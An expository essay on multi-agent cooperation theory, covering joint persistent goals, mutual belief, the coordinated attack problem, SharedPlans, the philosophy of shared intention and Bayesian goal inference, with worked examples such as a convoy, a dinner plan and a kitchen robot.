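# Cooperation among AI agents: what a shared commitment requires of each agent's design

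## What changes when a goal is shared

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. When several agents share a space, such as schedulers at an airport or self-driving cars on a motorway, each can often do better with the others' help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem of cooperation as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Research on groups of artificial agents goes back to the 1970s and 1980s. The formal theories of teamwork that appeared around 1990 started from an account of one agent acting alone and then described what a second agent adds.

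### One agent and its goal

The usual account of a single goal-directed agent divides its internal state into beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) defines each term by its function in the program, so using the terms implies nothing about minds. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong or out of date and can be stored in a variable or a database. Desires are its objectives, some of which may be incompatible. Intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen.

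An agent with intentions keeps to its choice and reconsiders it only when something significant has changed. A textbook decision-maker would instead work out the best action again after every change. Rao and Georgeff object that when the world changes about as fast as the agent can calculate, this uses up the time for acting, and the answer may be out of date when it arrives. A conventional program has the opposite fault, since it runs to the end whatever happens.

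Rao and Georgeff's program repeats one cycle. It reads the queue of new events, generates options, selects some to add to its intentions, performs an action if one is due, and takes in any new outside events. Before starting again, it deletes the desires and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. Their example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents, the sequencer, computes a landing order and an arrival time for each aircraft. It keeps to that schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in order, or no longer believes that the next one can make its time. If the wind shifts but every aircraft can still arrive as planned, the sequencer does not recalculate.

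Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, had proposed in 1990 to pin down commitment in just this way, by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal: a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. In the notation of Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, in *On Acting Together*, an agent x has a persistent goal p, for the reason q, under this condition:

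(PGOAL x p q) = (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

BEL marks what x believes, and GOAL marks what x wants. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. UNTIL [a] b means that b stays true until a becomes true.

Suppose a rover, alone on a plain, has the goal p that a certain rock is in its sample box, for the reason q that the rock is of scientific interest. Under the formula, the rover believes that the rock is not yet in the box, and it wants the rock there until it believes that the rock is in the box, can never get there, or is of no interest after all. All three grounds for dropping the goal depend on what the rover believes, so the definition allows it to give up if it wrongly thinks the rock is out of reach. The reason q is optional. Levesque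 and colleagues call a commitment without it fanatical, and the basic 1990 definition, as restated in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), has only the other two grounds.

A persistent goal determines when an agent may stop pursuing it, but does not by itself make the agent act. Singh criticized the original theory by pointing to a theorem under which an unlikely outcome was bound to happen, even if the agent did nothing, as long as the agent had a persistent goal for it, never came to believe it was impossible, and was right whenever it believed the outcome had been achieved. Creel and colleagues, who set out to answer Singh's criticisms, add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever.

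If the rover finds that its goal is impossible, it has nothing further to do about that goal and can turn to another rock. Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent has perfect insight into its own beliefs and goals, and that its goals never conflict with its beliefs. So once the rover believes that the rock can never reach the box, it no longer wants the rock there, and it knows this.

### A second agent

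The same rule works badly when two agents share a goal. Levesque and colleagues describe a convoy in which driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. Then A realises that he does not know where B lives. The rule requires him to drop the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Similarly, B may recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering how A will interpret it.

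The convoy can fail even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that they might. B might see A make a turn, conclude that A is lost, and make other plans. If B stops with car trouble, A might conclude that B knows the way and drive on. B might also hesitate to stop for fear that A will misread the stop.

The convoy differs from the rover because its members can know different things. When A finds that the goal is impossible, the pair has to give it up, but B doesn't yet know this. A joint commitment is one that several agents hold together, and it binds each of them to pursue the goal and keep the others informed of its status. In the formal version, called a joint persistent goal, A takes on the task of making the failure known when he abandons the original goal.

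An agent with a partner needs some idea of what the partner wants, as well as keeping track of the world and its own progress. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing between problems C and D without consulting each other. One wants to work on C whatever the other does. The other mostly wants to work on the same problem as him, which is worth 1 to her, while working alone on D is worth 0 and working alone on C is worth −0.1. If she doesn't know his preference, she does better to pick D unless she thinks the chance that he will pick C is above about 52 per cent (the figure follows from the payoffs). If she knows his preference, she picks C, and both get their best result.

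The partner has beliefs too, and some of them are about the agent. A self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car, and B's decision to pull over depended on what he thought A would think. An agent that reasons this way uses a nested model, which is a model of another agent that includes that agent's model of the first agent or of others.

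Whether the partner is still committed is a separate question, since commitment can lapse without any outward sign or may never have existed. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver who blocks a car park while he waits for a space. He would gladly let other drivers pass if he could be sure none of them would take the space.

Sharing a goal also raises the question of whose outcome counts, which cannot arise for a lone rover. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching text, gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together. If they both choose Bach, one gets 2 and the other 1; if they both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed; if they split up, both get 0. The total is 3 at either concert, so adding up the payoffs does not settle where to go. A welfare function, a formula that ranks joint outcomes by combining their values for each agent, needs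 a further principle to break the tie. The Foundation also expects that most people would rather have an assistant that negotiates good deals for them than one that always puts the common good first, and it treats the formal definition of a cooperative agent as an open research question.

### Mutual belief

A group has mutual belief in something when everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. For two agents x and y and a proposition p, the list begins:

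- x believes p, and y believes p;
- x believes that y believes p, and y believes that x believes p;
- x believes that y believes that x believes p, and the same with x and y exchanged.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may suppose that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge* calls the state before the remark "mutual knowledge" and the state after it "common knowledge". Mutual belief, as Levesque and colleagues use the term, corresponds to common knowledge, but with belief in place of knowledge, so a mutual belief can be false.

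The extra levels can change what people do, as another of the encyclopedia's examples shows. Two diners at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not his own, so each already knows that someone is messy. The cook announces that at least one of them is, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped his face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each diner then reasons that if his own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped his face at the first ring, so both wipe their faces at the second. The cook told them only what both already knew, but until he spoke neither could be sure that the other knew it. In the convoy, a signal from B that he knows his way home has a similar effect. A learns that the job is done, and B can be sure that A will not misread what he does next.

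### Common goals and mixed motives

How much such a signal can achieve depends on how far the agents' interests agree. Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a scale from pure common interest, where anything that raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', to pure conflict, where one agent's gain always comes with another's loss and cooperation is impossible. Mixed-motive settings, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, occupy the broad middle.

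Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, the vast majority of the 144 distinct games contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the players a reason to work together, even if only against the other one.

A team with one common goal belongs at the common-interest end. Its members gain nothing by cheating one another, so when they fail, the cause is ignorance, misunderstanding or inability. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described a couple who lose each other in a department store with no agreed meeting place. Both want only to meet, but without a phone call to settle on a place, each has to guess where the other expects them to look.

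A phone call does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a mixed-motive setting. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Let the payoffs be 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's given first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so two agents who each maximise their own payoff get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Better information was all the two researchers needed, but it doesn't help here, because A still gains 2 by defecting even if it knows exactly what B wants and that B will cooperate. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this unless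 something gives A a reason to keep it.

David Hume described a similar trap in 1740, one that plays out over a harvest season. Two neighbouring farmers, called Fiona and Alan in the encyclopedia's version, each need the other's help with the harvest, and Alan's corn ripens first. Fiona reasons that once his harvest is in, Alan will have nothing more to gain from her and will not return the favour. She therefore doesn't help him, he doesn't help her, and both lose a good part of their crops.

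### Two ways to declare a departure

Suppose the farmers agree to help each other anyway. To "declare" a departure from the agreement can mean two different things, making a statement about oneself or making one about one's partner.

Withdrawal is an agent's own exit from a joint commitment, whether or not the agent announces it. If Alan hurts his back and tells Fiona that he can no longer help, he announces his withdrawal. If he instead lets Fiona bring in his corn and then stays at home while she waits for him, he defects, meaning that he acts against the commitment while his partner still relies on it. A silent withdrawal can become a defection in this way.

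When Fiona sees nobody in the field, she may conclude that Alan has cheated her, tell the village and refuse to help him next year. She has then declared a defection, meaning that she has judged that her partner defected and acted on that judgement. She may be wrong, since Alan may have sent a message that never arrived.

Withdrawing from a shared goal and judging whether a partner has withdrawn call for different abilities. An agent with the perfect introspection that Levesque and colleagues assume always knows whether it has given up a goal, so before withdrawing it only has to decide whether and when to tell its partner. An agent that suspects its partner has given up can judge only from behaviour, and the partner's absence from a field is equally consistent with betrayal, a lost message and a broken cart. Both drivers in the convoy wrongly concluded that a partner had given up.

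Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their 1990 logic of joint commitment offers no criteria for avoiding deception or recognising a true commitment. It does imply that if one party doubts the other's goals, or merely believes that the other thinks it has doubts, mutual belief is missing and there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. Levesque and colleagues add that international treaties mostly depend on verification to calm suspicions when they arise.

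## What a joint commitment consists of

Levesque and colleagues set out to define how a convoy differs from ordinary traffic. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by stopping at red lights and keeping to their lanes, but they would not usually be called a team. One answer is that the drivers in a convoy have matching intentions and know it. The philosophers Tuomela and Miller and the computer scientists Grosz and Sidner had proposed accounts of joint intention along these lines.

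### Why matching intentions are not enough

Drivers A and B had matching intentions and knew it, yet either could still go his own way after privately finding the job finished or impossible, or after wrongly concluding that the other had done so. The problem remains even if they are willing to help each other. Suppose A would stop at once if B had to pull over. B may not know this and may keep driving with an overheating engine. Even if B does know, A may doubt that B knows, B may doubt that A knows that B knows, and so on without limit.

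A real convoy is more robust. Driver A signals when it is time to start. The drivers keep each other in sight, and neither pulls over without letting the other know. A avoids anything that would make it impossible for driver B to follow. B signals when he knows the way, and until he gives that signal, A assumes that B is still behind him. Levesque and colleagues want a definition of acting together from which these habits follow, so that the drivers don't have to agree on each one separately.

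The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection to Tuomela and Miller's account. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells, the graduates of a business school have all studied Adam Smith's argument that the pursuit of self-interest benefits everyone. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his own interests. Even if each believes that the others intend the same, they are not doing anything together. Searle concluded that cooperation needs a special kind of intention, of the form "we intend", which no combination of ordinary intentions can produce. Levesque and colleagues looked for a combination of ordinary intentions that would be enough for cooperation.

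### The joint persistent goal

The simplest way to extend the persistent goal from one agent to two is to treat the pair as a single agent and put mutual belief wherever the original definition has belief. That gives a first definition of the joint persistent goal (JPG) of agents x and y to achieve p, for the reason q:

(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (MG x y p))

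MB marks what x and y mutually believe. MG, for "mutual goal", means that they mutually believe that both want p:

(MG x y p) = (MB x y (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p))

Under this definition, the drivers mutually believe that B is not home yet and that both of them want to get him there. They keep believing that both want this until they mutually believe that the job is done, impossible or pointless.

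The computer scientist Henry Kautz noticed a flaw in the definition. Suppose A alone comes to believe that the goal is impossible. His goals cannot conflict with his beliefs, so he drops it and knows he has done so. The two drivers therefore no longer mutually believe that both want it. But the formula requires that mutual belief to last until they agree on the status of the goal, and B has heard nothing. The formula is therefore false, so the drivers never had a joint persistent goal in the first place. The definition fits only pairs in which neither agent can ever learn something before the other does.

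One could let the commitment lapse as soon as mutual belief does. But then any uncertainty about the other driver would end it, which is how the original convoy failed. Levesque and colleagues instead weaken the attitude that has to last. An agent x has a weak goal (WG) to achieve p, relative to its partner y, in any one of three cases:

- x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
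- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to mutually believe this;
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to mutually believe this.

In the notation:

(WG x y p) = [¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)] ∨ [(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))] ∨ [(BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]

The final definition of the joint persistent goal changes only the last part of the earlier one:

(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (WMG x y p))

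Agents x and y have a weak mutual goal (WMG) when they mutually believe that each has a weak goal relative to the other. At first, both drivers really want to get B home, and they mutually believe this. Later, B can't be sure that A still knows the way, only that A is either leading him or trying to let him know that A can't.

The definition covers q, the reason for the commitment, in less detail than p, the goal. If the agents mutually believe that q no longer holds, the commitment ends, whatever the status of p. Levesque and colleagues suggest using q as an escape clause, for instance with an expiry date. But the weak goal has no fourth case for an agent that privately finds that q has failed. As the definition stands, that agent must keep wanting p and is not required to tell its partner about q.

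### What follows from the definition

If x and y are the same agent, the joint persistent goal reduces to that agent's ordinary persistent goal, so the definition extends the earlier theory.

A more useful theorem is that when two agents have a joint persistent goal p, each also has p as a persistent goal of its own. Suppose that at some later moment x, one of the agents, believes neither that p is true nor that p is impossible. The pair cannot mutually believe either, because mutual belief would include x's belief. So, unless they have agreed to drop the reason q, x still has a weak goal. Two of the three cases of a weak goal require x to believe that p is true or impossible, so x must be in the third and still want p. Only individuals act, so Searle asked where their individual intentions come from if a joint intention is more than a sum of individual ones. On this account, they follow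 from the joint commitment. It also follows that an agent may not give up merely because it suspects that its partner has.

The theory's main prediction is that an agent who privately discovers that a joint goal is achieved or impossible is committed to making this mutually known. When A finds out that he cannot lead B home, he drops the goal, and the joint persistent goal ends. The weak mutual goal remains, because the drivers don't yet mutually believe that the trip is impossible. A is now in the third case of the weak goal, so he has a persistent goal of making the failure known to both of them, and he keeps it until they mutually believe it. The proof assumes that A will not change his mind about the impossibility. A parallel theorem covers success. Levesque and colleagues write the convoy as a program loop in which A leads and B follows while B does not know his way. The loop ends exactly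 when B knows his way, so once he does, he is committed to making this known, for example by signalling.

Agents usually reach mutual belief by communicating, so the theory predicts when teammates will send messages and what the messages will be about. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why contracts normally name concrete deliverables. A party to a contract has to achieve the goal and be ready to show the other party that it has, so a contract that obliged someone merely to think about a topic would be strange.

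The theory has B keep following A even when he suspects that A is about to call off the trip. This may waste some effort, but the waste is limited because A has committed himself to telling B if the trip becomes pointless. If each driver quit at the first doubt, the convoy would break up without good reason and leave both worse off, like two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) write more generally that agents accept the overhead of a joint activity in return for sharing the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

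### Joint intention

A goal can come about by luck or through someone else's work. For a single agent, intending an action means having a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that one was doing it. A joint intention (JI) to do an action a extends this to two agents:

(JI x y a q) = (JPG x y (DONE x y c?;a) q), where c = (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a)))

The expression c?;a means the action a with the condition c holding at its start. Here, c is the condition that x and y mutually believe they are doing a until they have done it. So a joint intention is a joint commitment to have done the action together, with both agents aware throughout that they are doing it.

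When two people carry a piano downstairs, one says "ready" before they lift, and small confirmations such as "uh-huh" sustain their mutual belief on the way down. If they take turns, each must make sure the other knows when his turn has come. Each cares about the other's part as well as his own, so if one does his part and sees the other struggle, he will want to redo his own so that the whole comes out right. But neither is committed to his own part by itself, since lifting one end of a piano alone achieves nothing. If one hurts his wrist and cannot lift, the other may refuse to lift his end even though he still could.

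### When messages can get lost

All of this depends on the agents being able to reach mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues simply assume that they always can, and that an agent that has once judged a goal unachievable never changes its mind. They mention the agent that finds it impossible to get word to its partner, and set the case aside. (Suspicion, as noted earlier, can also prevent mutual belief and with it the joint commitment.)

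The coordinated attack problem shows how much the assumption of common knowledge requires. Two allied generals camp on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack at the same time, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messengers who cross the valley, and the enemy may capture any messenger. One general sends word to attack at dawn. Even if the message arrives, he does not know that it has, so he will not risk an attack. The other general sends a confirmation, but she does not know whether it arrives. If he confirms that he received it, he does not know whether that message arrives either. Each message that gets through adds one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

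Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990) that generals who cannot count on delivery never gain common knowledge of the plan by sending messages, and that they cannot coordinate an attack without that knowledge. Suppose some scheme guarantees that the generals never attack separately but sometimes leads them to attack together. Take the case in which they attack together after the fewest deliveries. The general who sent the last message to arrive cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. The other general would then have to attack too, after one delivery fewer, which contradicts the choice of case. The scheme avoids this contradiction only if they sometimes attack after no deliveries at all, which generals who need to agree on a time will not do. The possibility of capture is therefore enough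 to stop the attack even if every messenger gets through, just as the possibility of a private discovery was enough to unsettle the convoy.

Under a joint persistent goal, a driver who has lost his way and has only an unreliable radio must pursue mutual belief until he reaches it, but no number of calls will give him and his partner common knowledge. If he comes to think that mutual belief is also out of reach, he cannot even keep it as a goal, since his goals may not conflict with his beliefs. However, the theorem is about knowledge, and the definition requires only belief. If both drivers assume that the radio works, a single call can produce mutual belief, although that belief may be false. An expiry date can also end the commitment without any message, provided that both drivers can rely on their clocks.

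### Belief at the moment of acting

In a later paper, *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern argue that a team often does not need common belief (another name for mutual belief). They trace the opposing view, that a team does need it, through more than 25 years of work, including that of Levesque and colleagues.

They describe a General Y, who finds an enemy camp but is too weak to defeat it. She knows that General Z, who is unaware of the enemy, will pass at noon the next day, but she has to move on before then. Following their common training, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that Z has been captured, and she concludes that the enemy will escape. Z arrives at noon and attacks, and the traps stop the retreat. The two generals have defeated the enemy together,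 but they never had common belief in what they were doing, because Z did not know about the enemy before noon and Y believed from 11:30 on that Z would never come.

But each of them had the right beliefs when acting. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack and that, when he did, he would believe she had set them. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps in the belief that he would attack. In another version of the story, Y sets traps in the south and later in the west, so there is no single moment at which she acts. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore tie the beliefs to the actions. E(ψ) means that every member of the group believes ψ whenever that member is acting for the group. The members have action-stamped common belief in ψ if E(ψ) holds, E(E(ψ)) holds, and so on without end.

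The difference could determine whether a robot does its job. In another of their examples, an earthquake has brought down a building that rescuers can enter safely but cannot safely leave. The commander can wait a week for a heavy machine, or send a team in to strengthen parts of the roof so that a smaller robot can take it apart from outside. He sends the team and tells them that the robot should arrive in two or three hours, but it takes about eight. By then, the robot can't rule out that the rescuers have given up on it. If its program requires common belief before a joint action, it will not start, and everyone inside will have to wait for the heavy machine. If its program requires action-stamped common belief, it can start immediately, because the rescuers held the right beliefs when they did their part.

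Friedenberg and Halpern also prove that action-stamped common belief is, "in a sense", both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. They think any joint behaviour should meet the condition that whenever an agent acts for the group, it believes that all the members will do their part. Two robbers who hit the same bank on the same day, each unaware of the other, do not meet this condition, even if each happens to disable the half of the alarm system that the other has overlooked. By their theorem, the condition holds throughout a model exactly when the agents have action-stamped common belief that all the members will do their part.

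The short proof shows why the levels of belief are endless. The condition has to hold in every course of events in the model, including every one that an agent considers possible. So an agent that acts believes that the others will do their part, that they believe this when they act, and so on. A designer can use the theorem to decide which beliefs to aim for, but it does not explain how agents would come to share such a model.

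Friedenberg and Halpern's argument also doesn't help the generals in the coordinated attack, because they accept that agents who must act simultaneously need common belief. The same applies to two drivers in a convoy, who lead and follow at the same time. The argument also leaves open what an agent owes its partner after discovering a reason to drop the plan. When General Y hears that Z is lost, she abandons the plan without trying to tell him. With a weak goal, she would have tried to let him know that she thought it had failed.

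The approach extends to groups whose membership changes. For example, the first firefighters to reach a burning building can start work before anyone knows who else will come. Membership then depends on the time, and the only beliefs that matter are those of the people who are members when they act.

### Plans that the partners have not finished

Levesque and colleagues start from an action that the partners have already identified. Often people agree to do something before they know how they will do it. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, built a theory called SharedPlans for this situation. Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan for the dinner, they need:

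- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of smaller actions and constraints, which may still have gaps;
- individual intentions that the two of them make dinner, and that each partner succeed in his or her part;
- individual plans for the parts that one person does, and a further collaborative plan for the dessert.

The theory uses two kinds of individual intention and has no basic attitude of joint intention. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna, which stops her from getting in his way but does not commit her to cooking it. If there is only one lasagna pan, she cannot plan to use it for the appetizer. Her intention that they make dinner would not rule this out by itself, because she might reason that Dan could make spaghetti instead. The second kind of intention also leads her to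 consider helping him.

Kate and Dan must both know the recipe for the dessert, but only Kate has to know the one for the appetizer. Dan has to believe that there is a recipe she can succeed with, and that she has chosen one and believes she can carry it out. He could hold either belief without the other. For example, he might be sure that she could make mushroom puffs but think that she doubts it herself.

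Because the theory limits how much detail partners must share, they can follow its rules and still get in each other's way. If Kate does not know that Dan's lasagna calls for mushrooms, she may use them all in the appetizer. To prevent every such conflict, the partners would have to tell each other all the details of their plans or work out every way in which the other might proceed. Grosz and Kraus consider neither practical. They leave the amount of shared detail to the designer, who has to weigh the burden of sending more messages against the harm a conflict would do.

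A plan can start with very little in it. The partners may have agreed only on a way to find a recipe. If one of them fails at a step, the plan becomes less complete and they have to repair it. The theory also distinguishes partners from contractors. If Kate and Dan hire someone to make the dessert, they intend that he succeed, but he does not have to care whether their dinner succeeds.

The two theories disagree about whether an agent that gives up on a joint goal must tell its partner. If Kate finds that she cannot make the appetizer but still intends that they make dinner, she looks for actions that would help, and telling Dan is usually one of them. If she gives up on the whole dinner, nothing about the dinner itself obliges her to tell him in SharedPlans, though she may have another reason to, such as wanting him to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus consider the duty to inform in Levesque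 and colleagues' theory too rigid, and they point out that some people explain themselves when they drop out and others do not. Their version is more flexible, but it gives up the guarantee of being told, which made it reasonable for B to keep following A.

Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, later added rules for changing a shared plan. If Kate intends that they cook today at seven and Dan intends that they cook tomorrow at nine, they won't cook together. The partners' intentions about the joint activity must therefore match, and to keep them matched, the partners may change them only as the group decides. Kate can decide alone how to make the appetizer because the group has left that decision to her, but she can't move the dinner to eight by herself. A group decision is an agreement that obliges each member to adjust their own intentions to fit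 it.

### Bratman and Gilbert

The philosophers Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert disagree about whether such obligations are part of acting together. Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions, which each participant has, of the form "I intend that we J", where J is the joint activity. Two people who both intend that they paint a house together do not yet share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. So each must also intend that their more detailed plans fit together, and to act in accordance with the other's intentions as well as his own. Since a rational person keeps his own intentions consistent, this last intention makes his partner's plans a constraint on his.

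David Velleman objected that people can intend only what is up to them. If I can settle by myself that we will dine together, you have no say in it, and the dinner is hardly shared. Bratman replied that someone can intend more than he controls, as long as he can reasonably predict the rest. For example, a person can intend to work on his tan this afternoon if he can reasonably expect sunshine. A partner, unlike the weather, makes choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that one can predict what someone will do and still regard it as a free choice. On Bratman's view, an artificial agent can have a shared intention only if it can predict what its partners will do.

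Gilbert's central example is two people, Jack and Sue, walking together. If Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that he had an obligation to her to notice and slow down. Gilbert traces this obligation to a joint commitment, which she treats as a basic concept and does not define through individual attitudes. She holds that people enter a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to do so and can rescind it only if all of them agree, so Jack cannot release himself from the walk without Sue's agreement.

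Bratman accepts that partners usually have obligations to one another, but explains these by a general moral principle that people should meet expectations they have deliberately created. His example is a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together. The pillager has no right to complain that his partner is slacking, because no one can be obliged to do his share of a crime, yet the two are clearly acting together. Gilbert answers that the obligation exists but is not a moral one, and that it binds even people whose partners forced them to join. Her critics find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. Some also think the account is circular, since expressing readiness to one another seems to be something people already do together.

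The joint persistent goal falls between Gilbert's account and Bratman's. An agent that believes the goal is impossible may drop it without asking anyone, which Gilbert's rule on rescinding does not provide for, but it must then make its reason known, which Bratman does not require. A change of heart alone does not release it. To end a commitment whose goal is still possible, both agents must reach mutual belief that the reason q has lapsed. Levesque and colleagues describe this as an agreement to dissolve the commitment, which is close to Gilbert's view.

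### What an agent would have to represent

Under each account, a program must track different things. A lone agent with a persistent goal needs to track only its own beliefs about whether the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

| Account | About the task | About the partners |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque and colleagues | Whether the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant | Whether they mutually believe the same about the goal, and that each still has at least a weak goal |
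| Friedenberg and Halpern | Who should act, and when | What each believes at the moment of acting |
| Grosz and Kraus | A recipe with possible gaps, who does each step, which resources it needs | Whether each can do the assigned step and intends to |
| Bratman | The agent's own plan for the joint activity | Their intentions and detailed plans, as constraints on its own |
| Gilbert | What the parties have committed themselves to | Who has expressed readiness, who owes what to whom, who has agreed to end the commitment |

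No program can store the endless list of beliefs that mutual belief involves. It can instead store a single entry recording that the partners mutually believe something, and use a rule for adding such entries, for instance after a message and one acknowledgement. The coordinated attack problem shows that such a rule will sometimes be wrong when messages can get lost, so the designer has to decide how much confirmation is enough. Levesque and colleagues left turning the logic into software to others, whose work includes the teamwork program STEAM.

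Grosz and Hunsberger base their architecture on IRMA, a design for a single agent by Bratman, Israel and Pollack that contains beliefs, desires, a library of recipes, and intentions arranged into plans. IRMA has one module for deliberation and no separate record of decisions, because a lone agent makes a choice and changes its intentions in the same step. For a team, they split this step in two. One new module handles the agent's part in group decisions, following explicit rules such as unanimous consent or an auction. A new store holds the group's decisions and the resulting obligations, and another module then updates the agent's intentions to match. The agent can therefore be party to a group decision before it has worked that decision into its own plans, which cannot happen in IRMA.

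## Working out what other agents want

Bratman's account and Grosz and Kraus's theory both require an agent to have beliefs about what its partners intend or will do, but neither explains how the agent forms those beliefs. A partner may announce its goal, but if it is silent, unclear or untruthful, the agent needs goal inference, which means estimating what another agent wants from what it does and says. The lone rover never has to do this, because the rock it has to find has no goals.

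### Reasoning back from an action to a goal

Planning goes from a goal to the actions that serve it. Goal inference goes the other way, which is why researchers also call it inverse planning. For each goal that the partner might have, the agent works out how likely the partner would be to act as it did. Bayes' rule turns these figures into probabilities for the goals:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

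P(g) is the probability the agent assigned to goal g before seeing action a. P(a | g) is the probability that a partner with goal g would take action a, and P(g | a) is the probability the agent assigns to goal g after seeing action a. The sum runs over all candidate goals g′ so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a kitchen robot works beside a cook who is either making soup or clearing up, and it considers the two equally likely. The cook takes a step towards the stove. The robot estimates that he would do this with probability 0.8 if he were making soup and 0.3 if he were clearing up. The probability of soup rises from 0.5 to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.73. If he takes another step towards the stove, the robot repeats the calculation with 0.73 as the starting probability of soup and gets about 0.88. A third step raises it to about 0.95.

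This repetition assumes that the steps are independent once the goal is fixed. If the cook is going to the stove to fetch a cloth, all three steps have the same cause, and the robot has counted one piece of evidence three times.

How sure the robot needs to be depends on the choice it faces. The researcher in Dafoe and colleagues' example needed to be only about 52 per cent sure that her colleague would pick problem C, so raising her estimate from 73 to 88 per cent would not change her choice.

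### Where the inference fails

Several goals often explain the same behaviour. If the cook is as likely to step towards the stove when clearing up as when making soup, the robot's probabilities don't change, however many steps he takes. The robot then has to wait for an action that better distinguishes the two goals, ask him, or do something that helps either way. The problem is worse if his real goal, such as warming his hands, is not on the robot's list. The probabilities of the listed goals must still add up to 1, so the robot will still become 88 per cent confident that he wants to make soup.

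Partners also make mistakes. If the robot assumes that a cook who is making soup never opens the dishwasher, a single absent-minded opening sets the probability of soup to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Designers can avoid this by allowing for some random behaviour. Suppose the robot assumes that one step in five is random and equally likely to go towards the stove or away from it. The two likelihoods change from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.74 and 0.34, and the robot learns more slowly, so its estimate after two steps is 0.83 instead of 0.88.

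In mixed-motive settings, a partner may fake a goal, which does more damage. A cook who is clearing up but wants the robot to think otherwise can walk to the stove just as a soup-maker would. If the robot ignores this possibility, its estimate that the cook is making soup reaches 0.88, as before, and is wrong. If it assumes that half of the cooks who are clearing up would pretend, its estimate can never rise above two thirds, even after a thousand steps, because a pretender and a real soup-maker behave the same way.

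Finally, a partner's goal may depend on what it thinks the agent's goal is. In Dafoe and colleagues' example, a researcher mostly wants to work on whatever her colleague works on. If he sees her reading about problem D, he learns that she expects him to choose it, but little about which problems she likes. To interpret her actions, he needs a nested model, one that includes her model of him.

### Models that contain models

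A lone agent that cannot see everything already uses Bayes' rule to estimate the state of the world. The standard framework for its planning is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the chance that an action turns one state into another, the observations the agent may get, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent assigns a probability to every state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time.

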